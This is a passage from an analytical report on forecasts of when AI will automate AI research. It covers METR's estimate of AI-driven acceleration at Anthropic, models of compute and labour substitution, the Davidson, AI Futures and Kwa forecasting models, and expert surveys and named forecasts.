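The run that reaches the target is a tenth as large in the last row as in the first. These figures mix industry-wide growth rates with one company's speed-up, and nobody has shown that the index tracks effective compute that closely. The downward trend is more reliable than the exact numbers, and it fits McCandlish's account of how little compute most of Anthropic's recent models took, although both claims rest on the company's own records.

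### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Its guess of 80 per cent refers to October 2026. Outsiders can also weigh three kinds of evidence that METR had: what staff said, how much code they produced, and the scores.

In informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, staff who used the most capable unreleased model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

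The code is a firmer starting point. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for a researcher's total output, which includes more than code. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, every standard economic model he tried shows that coding agents alone more than doubled that output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

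A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that if coding and other work cannot replace each other, someone who spends half the day on each could at most double their output, even with instant coding, because the other work would fill the whole day. They would have no use for eight times the code. So either AI has also helped with the other work, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

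Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI credit that belongs to chips. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute. Companies also spend computation on experiments, and METR's published findings do not exclude faster growth there. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

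In the calculation above, software progress sped up about 2.9 times, since 25-fold growth a year is 2.9 times as fast as threefold growth on a logarithmic scale. Under the formula, that speed-up requires about seven times the research labour if research compute stays on its old path, or 2.9 times as much of each if both increase by the same factor. Tadepalli argues that a sensible company would increase both, because researchers who can try more ideas need more computation to test them.

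Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, gives his split of the acceleration: 44 per cent to AI, 36 per cent to research compute and 20 per cent unexplained. It also quotes Anthropic researchers from METR's interviews. One said that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another said that code no longer held them back, only ideas and compute.

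Additional compute probably gets more expensive as Anthropic buys more of it, because chips are scarce and every experiment takes processors away from training or from customers. Tadepalli assumes a constant price. If each doubling of research compute made the next unit about 2.5 times as expensive, Anthropic would have added much less of it and METR's figure of 80 per cent would still hold. Nobody outside the company knows the price it faces. The split between AI and compute also depends on what counts as a cause, because in Tadepalli's account Anthropic added the compute in response to AI's help.

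### Whether research stalls without more computation for experiments

If AI can do the work of researchers, a company could in principle run millions of AI researchers. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computation. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If computation becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, and companies respond by using 3 per cent more of it per researcher, the elasticity is 3.

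An elasticity above 1 means that enough of one input can replace the other. Below 1, progress hits a ceiling set by the scarce input. In the standard formula, with equal weights,

progress = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is research compute, L is research labour and σ is the elasticity. (Greenblatt's formula is the case of σ = 1, with slightly unequal weights.) Holding K fixed and multiplying L gives:

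| Elasticity (σ) | Speed of progress with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | about 330 times |

The bottom three rows are fairly close together with ten times the labour, so the speed-up seen at Anthropic is not enough to tell which of them is right, but they are far apart with a thousand times the labour.

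Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in 2025, using data on staff, wages, research compute and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline specification, compute per researcher rose much more than proportionally as compute became cheaper relative to wages, which gave an elasticity of about 2.6.

Whitfill and Wu's other specification assumes that researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best current ones, so it counts compute as the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could afford. These experiments have become more expensive because the largest models have grown faster than the price of computation has fallen. Companies did not run fewer of them per researcher, as they would have if researchers could replace experiments, so the estimate came out at about zero. The same data thus support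 both the top and bottom rows of the table, and four companies over eleven years is very little data for a relationship this sensitive.

Which of the two is right depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. In 2025, Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated the computation used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more FLOP than it took to train GPT-2, or on hardware no faster than eight H100 chips. Among the innovations that used substantial resources, the computation required doubled each year. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, so the experiments were shrinking relative to those runs.

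Barnett's result favours the higher elasticity, but half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, because the two largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found both grow with scale. A small laboratory could also have tested many of Barnett's innovations without being able to tell which would still help in a model a thousand times larger.

METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic's redactions include the analysis behind that view. Several forecasters nonetheless moved their predicted dates for automated research earlier after reading METR's report.

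The finding describes a company that can keep adding chips, and Tadepalli thinks it is true for that reason. It is not evidence that research would continue at the same pace if research compute stopped growing, which is the case where the rows of the table differ.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

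### How much agents can contribute

Both the formula and the table assume that a company can multiply research labour by buying more agents. Tom Cunningham's *Expenditure on Agents*, written at METR in April 2026, gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that agents usually either do a task for less than a person would charge or can't do it at all. A company can therefore solve many problems cheaply with agents but then gains little by spending more on them, so its return on agent spending falls more steeply than its return on people.

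In July 2026 METR turned this into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the point at which an agent becomes more expensive than a human. If the horizon is short, 1,000 times the spending on agents buys far less than 1,000 times the research labour, and the right-hand column of the table describes something no company can yet buy. Only part of research can then be automated this way, whatever the elasticity between labour and compute. This is evidence against accepting the staff's twelvefold estimate as it stands, and it fits what they told METR in interviews, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

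Redwood Research disputes that cost will hold automation back. It calculates that, for tasks frontier models finish about half the time, completing the work with a model costs roughly 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the models have improved. Total spending is growing because the tasks are longer. Redwood's figure is compatible with Cunningham's argument, since both imply that ability limits agents more than cost does.

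METR's July paper leaves out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic says Opus 5 abandons dead ends sooner than its predecessor and needs 26 per cent fewer steps for similar results, both of which would lengthen the horizon. The assessment at Anthropic covered models that finished training as late as October, and METR saw some signs there that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

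## Models that forecast the date of automated AI research

METR's assessment describes the pace of progress inside one company in October 2026. Forecasting the date of the automated researcher also requires predicting how that pace will change as AI takes over more of the work. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's work, does this from a training requirement like hers. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published another model in December 2025 and inferred the requirement from the tasks that AI systems could already do. Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the problem to eight parameters in February 2026.

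### The feedback equation

All three models contain a version of the same equation for S, the efficiency of the best training recipe:

dS/dt = L^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is research labour, whether it comes from people or from AI, and C is the computation available for experiments. Together the first two factors make up the research effort, which Greenblatt's formula also describes. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

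growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β

The parameter β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.8, a company whose recipe has become ten times as efficient needs about six times the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

Once AI does the research, a better recipe also gives the company more or better researchers on the same chips. If research effort is proportional to S^m, the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(m−β), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the one before. Progress then speeds up without new chips if m is larger than β, and slows down if m is smaller.

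Here is an example with β at 0.8 and a first doubling that takes a year. The times are in months.

| Research effort after each doubling of efficiency | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times as much (m = 1.3) | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 |
| 1.7 times as much (m = 0.8) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 1.4 times as much (m = 0.5) | 12 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 95 |

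After two years the three companies would have completed about 2.6, 2 and 1.8 doublings. Measurements of algorithmic progress are too rough to distinguish these cases, so forecasters mostly have to guess which row applies.

Davidson uses the reciprocal of β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. His best guess is 1.25, which makes β 0.8. He based this on the cautious assumption, which Cotra also made, that efficiency doubles every 2.5 years for the recipes that matter. In most areas that researchers had measured, it doubled every one to two years. He estimated that a less cautious figure would make his forecast two to five years earlier.

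### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, forecast when AI could readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, which is a broader target than automated AI research. He assumed that some amount of computation would have been enough to reach this target with the recipes of 2020, and that better recipes only reduce the amount needed. His best guess for the 2020 amount was 10^36 FLOP. For the uncertainty, he took Cotra's distribution, which spans more than ten orders of magnitude, and raised it by one order of magnitude because his target was harder than hers.

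Davidson then estimated how much less computation would produce an AI able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. He settled on four orders of magnitude less, or 10^32 FLOP, and thought anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence for this estimate is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times the computation of GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might make up the difference, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability in people and animals suggest about two.

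At each small step, the simulation multiplies recipe efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending on the largest training run to get effective compute, then converts that into the share of tasks AI can do. AI's work then adds to research on algorithms and chips, and to the economy that funds it. If AI does a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so output grows by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − x). Davidson let plentiful AI labour raise that factor further, up to 1 ÷ (1 − x)^3. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by two to eight.

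Under his best guesses, AI takes about five years to go from automating a fifth of tasks to automating all of them, and would take about twelve without AI's help along the way. His median date for full automation was 2043, and he expected superintelligence less than a year later. If human-level AI turned out to require less than about 10^28 FLOP, developers might reach it before they owned enough chips to run many copies, but he thought superintelligence would probably still follow within a year.

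Davidson also tested the effect of training a smaller model and letting it think for longer. He calculated that by the time anyone could carry out a 10^36 FLOP training run, the same chips could run about ten trillion copies of the resulting model. Using some of that capacity for longer thinking might cut the training requirement by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and it moved his best-guess date about five years earlier.

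*Takeoff speeds update* reran the model with newer evidence and replaced the biological requirement with one based on existing systems. Its central assumption is that the best models of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. Davidson's curve puts six orders of magnitude between 1 per cent and 100 per cent, so full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, about 5,000 times less than he had assumed. The 2.5 per cent is a guess, which the update describes as hard to ground in data, and it gives 1 to 10 per cent as a reasonable range.

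### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also measures progress in effective compute, but its builders thought that by 2025 trends in what AI can do were better evidence for the requirement than the brain. The model passes through five milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace a company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do all AI research, making the human researchers obsolete |
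| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

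The first stage, up to the Automated Coder, depends on time horizons. METR gives AI systems programming tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A system's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80 per cent of the time. The forecasters choose a horizon long enough for AI to replace coders entirely, then extend the trend in horizons to estimate the effective compute at which AI reaches it.

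In spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of about four hours. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double nine times. At one doubling every four months, that takes three years, until spring 2029. The required length is a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, asked in December 2025 whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. At the same rate of doubling, the horizon would reach those two lengths about three and a half years apart.

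The shape of the trend matters even more. The project's forecasters think horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Kwa, who studied the model closely, found that changing only the parameter for this effect could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

In the second stage, AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of computation for experiments, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. Taste therefore largely determines whether the third stage becomes an explosion. In the model, m is the number of times research taste doubles with each doubling of effective compute. If m is larger than β, progress can accelerate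 through taste alone.

In the median case of Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20 per cent longer than the last if only research taste improves. The doublings get shorter in 38 per cent of his simulations. Growth in computation still drives progress, so ASI followed the Automated Coder within three years in 43 per cent of the runs. Lifland used his judgement to raise that to 60 per cent, because the model leaves out AI's effect on designing and making chips.

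### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, was too complicated and leaned too heavily on time horizons. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has no horizons and no separate research taste. The share of research tasks that AI can do, f, depends directly on the effective compute of the best model:

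f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. People do the remaining tasks, so research labour becomes L ÷ (1 − f), where L now counts only humans. This formula matches the bottom of Davidson's range because Kwa assumes that more AI work on one task cannot make up for missing human work on another. He also assumes that automation approaches 100 per cent without reaching it.

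Kwa guessed that AI could do 25 to 50 per cent of research tasks in January 2026. He assumed that recipes were then becoming five times as efficient each year. In his model, computation grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, and β varies from 0.3 to 1. In the median simulation, AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research in late 2032.

This model cannot produce an explosion from software alone. When f is close to 1, research effort grows as S^(αv), so m is α × v. The most favourable values in Kwa's ranges make m about 0.23, which is below the lowest β he allows. The forecast date depends mostly on steady growth in computation and continued improvement in recipes, yet it still falls in the early 2030s. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. His own assumptions could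 produce a later date only if better models led slowly to more automation and ideas quickly became harder to find.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

In April 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was already 2028. Other team members had later medians, so the story was closer to an 80th-percentile fast case, though many readers took its title as a forecast.

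AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two main forecasters' medians for AGI, by which they mean TED-AI. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, as shown in the last row.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
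| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Changes to the modelling delayed the forecast in 2025 more than new evidence did. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of the effect of partial automation. The old model had assumed that a lasting doubling of research effort would permanently double the growth rate of efficiency, which amounts to setting β to zero. Its developers had not realised this. A programming error had also exaggerated how much early AI would help. Slower growth in computation and staff, the need for experiments, and revised estimates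 of time horizons each added about a year.

The April 2026 forecasts moved the other way because of new data. The time horizons METR measured were growing faster than the forecasters had thought, and Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to cut the horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that cut makes his forecast about six months earlier.

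By August the project had added two other measures to horizons, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives it the most weight of the three. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 would add less than four months. The weak point is the estimate of the current uplift. An experiment by METR had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low, while staff surveys at Anthropic gave 4.

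### The November update

METR's report on Anthropic changed these dates again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated on 10 November that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is roughly what METR's figures imply if AI caused 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive one, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. Thezvi recalls that Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year.

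Speeding up overall progress 1.7 times takes much more than a 1.7-fold rise in researchers' productivity. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, it takes 2.6 times the research labour. In Kwa's model, which gives labour less weight, it takes at least 4.5 times the labour, and AI would already have to be doing at least 78 per cent of research tasks. If METR is right about Anthropic, either Kwa's model has also fallen behind or labour matters more than he assumed.

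The update uses several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
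| A simple model by Davidson, if software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median was previously about 2030. The forecasters' probabilities of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

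Most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, and several on METR's reading of it, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Tadepalli's split is right and AI caused only 44 per cent of the acceleration, its contribution falls from 1.7 to about 1.4 times. The earliest date also comes from the least reliable procedure. The observed speed-up was very unlikely under the forecasters' model, and they kept only the few simulations that matched it. Those simulations have unusual parameters and are a good guide only if the model's original parameters were wrong and its structure was right. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

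Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters moved their estimates in the right direction but too far. He puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also thinks the forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration.

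### Time horizons on real work

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the forecasts start from an overestimate of what AI can do, because benchmarks favour well-defined problems over the messy ones that researchers face. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in the autumn of 2026 on their own staff's use of AI. The 80 per cent time horizon was about nine minutes at Google. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the company's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

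Forecasters who convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons get roughly six to nine hours, which is 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the benchmark trend suggested.

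Part of the gap was expected, because METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold leaves a factor of three or four, which is about two doublings, or eight months at the recent rate. Naam himself notes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. His evidence on growth challenges the forecasts more, because a gap that keeps widening would delay the date much further. But that evidence covers only a few months at one company, and staff who trust a model more may give it vaguer and harder work, which would keep its measured success down.

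The AI Futures Project can also reply that its forecast now gives horizons less weight than coding uplift. A company can get a large speed-up from an AI with a short horizon if people cut the work into small pieces and check the results. This reply is less useful for the SAR, which by definition works without people. It also doesn't support the November update, because METR measured Anthropic's acceleration on benchmark scores. If those scores are rising faster than the models' usefulness, the 1.7 figure is too high.

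### How the date depends on the compute requirement

Only Davidson's model takes a requirement in FLOP as an input, and he calculated what happens when it changes. The update to his model allows the same comparison at two growth rates:

| Version of Davidson's model | Requirement in FLOP, with 2020 recipes | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 10^33 | 2038 |
| Best guess | 10^36 | 2044 |
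| Best guess | 10^39 | 2050 |
| Many simulations, Cotra's distribution | Median about 10^36 | 2043 |
| Many simulations, lower distribution | Median about 10^31 | 2034 |
| Updated, original growth rates | 10^36 | 2040 |
| Updated, original growth rates | 2 × 10^32 | 2032 |
| Updated, faster growth | 10^36 | Late 2034 |
| Updated, faster growth | 2 × 10^32 | Late 2028 |

A tenfold error in the computation requirement moves the forecast date by about two years at Davidson's growth rates and by a little over a year and a half at the faster rates.

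In Kwa's model the requirement depends on his guesses about how much AI can already do and how quickly automation responds to better models (v). If AI had automated 37.5 per cent of research tasks by January 2026 and v is in the middle of its range, reaching 99 per cent takes about two million times that month's effective compute. If the best model at that time took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, as Grok 4 did, the requirement would be 10^33 FLOP with the recipes of January 2026. The ends of his range for v give factors of about two thousand and two billion. If effective compute grows 13-fold every year, the smaller factor would put 99 per cent automation at the start of 2029 and the larger in 2034, so a millionfold difference in the requirement moves the date by just over five years.

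The AI Futures Model accounts for the computation used in training, experiments and running AI coders, but its forecasters don't have to state a requirement in FLOP. They instead set the level of effective compute from horizons, uplift or revenue. In August they switched the model's main display from effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index, partly because treating training compute as the one number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught".

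Their dates still imply a limit on the size of the training run. If the largest runs keep growing 3.6-fold a year from Astra's 10^27 FLOP, a SAR that arrives by the end of 2027 will have taken no more than about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Kwa's assumptions about computation, which start from Grok 4, allow a run of around 10^29 FLOP by late 2032, and better recipes supply the rest of the two-million-fold increase.

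## What experts say when asked for a date

The models in the last section combine many guesses to produce a date, while surveys ask people for the date directly. Respondents can draw on everything they know, even things no model includes, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded and who is asked.

### The researchers' survey of 2023

The largest survey of this kind, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers in autumn 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers told respondents to consider only what would be feasible, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. Each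 respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, and the average of these curves gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

Another question, which 774 people answered, was about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The average forecast reached 50 per cent in 2116, 69 years later than for machines that beat people at every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together if the answers were consistent. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents in 2016 put an even chance of full automation 122 years away.

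Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap. Respondents to the labour question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and whichever job they thought machines would take last, which may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases. They may also have thought of physical work or the time it takes to adopt a technology. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume no disruption.

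A smaller change in format also moved the HLMI date. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2057, 34 years ahead, and the second by 2040, 17 years ahead. The published date of 2047 weights the two formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

### An early test in mathematics

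The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can already be checked. Respondents expected AI to be able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or about 2050. Each of the seven carries a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude. OpenAI had released a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

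More recent forecasters did better, though they also expected a longer wait. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, gave a central estimate of a 60 per cent chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of them put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter at 30 per cent. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, remarked that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

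Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a proof and developers can train on the result. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The failed forecast is therefore good evidence that researchers underestimate how fast AI improves at work with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence about the date of HLMI, which also requires AI to do every other kind of work.

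### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

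The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80 per cent gives roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. Without the assumption, the median date is therefore nearer 2057 than 2050. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 on the same assumption.

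The panel also forecast when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time on METR's test. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Experts expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was already 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Models had roughly reached eight hours by the autumn, about three years before the experts' date, according to the benchmark conversions that Naam criticises. His evidence from real work suggests that this need not imply much about AGI.

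In an earlier wave of the panel, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that panellists had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. Someone certain of moderate progress might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. According to titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings stood. The AGI question avoids this mistake because panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree.

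### Named forecasts of 2026

Ajeya Cotra's view has changed a good deal since her 2020 report. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. She argued that long software projects usually break down into smaller pieces, so agents that can manage 80-hour tasks might keep going on projects of almost any size. She still gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026, and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

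Ryan Greenblatt uses Cotra's notion of parity, the point at which a company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. People might still contribute something after that. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), he gave a 30 per cent chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028 and a median of early 2031. He gave full automation by the end of 2028 about a 26 per cent chance, up from his earlier estimate of around 15 per cent.

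He changed his mind because of AI's performance on software tasks whose results are easy to check. He had expected the time horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about twenty times as long. His agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects. But on a hard AI research task they made only about a week's progress, because they chose poor ideas and wasted computation.

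By August Greenblatt expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031 and AI that beats people at every job around 2033, as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ryan Greenblatt*. Yet he also expected the second milestone to follow within about a year of the first. These forecasts are compatible because the median of a total delay can be longer than the sum of the median delays. Suppose the first milestone has a 60 per cent chance of taking one year and otherwise takes ten, and the step from there to the second independently has the same odds. The median for each step is one year, but both steps are short in only 36 per cent of cases, so the median time to the second milestone is eleven years. Subtracting one published median from another can therefore overestimate the time between the milestones.

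Paul Christiano, who co-invented the technique of training models on human feedback, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself. In November he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). The autumn's results in mathematics and computer science and METR's report on Anthropic had influenced his estimate. The results led him to ask what would happen if machine learning went the same way, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

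| Forecaster | Milestone | Date of forecast | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Autumn 2023 | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | Autumn 2023 | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065, on the same condition |
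| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Undated | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| Cotra | Full automation of AI research | Early 2026 | None given | 10% in 2026 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | By spring 2026 | Early 2030 | None given |
| Cotra | Parity in producing AI, including chips and factories | By spring 2026 | Mid-2032 | None given |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | Spring 2026 | Early 2031 | 30% by end of 2028 |
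| Greenblatt | AI better than people at every job | August 2026 | About 2033 | None given |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, without a slowdown | November 2026 | None given | About 33% within a year |

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Scott Alexander's row comes from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He puts a quarter of his probability on dates after 2045, partly out of general doubt about his own reasoning and partly because some smart people think AI will develop like an ordinary technology. His more specific worries are that AI might improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where there is less to train on, or that a shortage of computation around 2028 might matter more than he expects. He gives only a 50 per cent chance that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge work within ten years of becoming able to do 90 per cent of those jobs.

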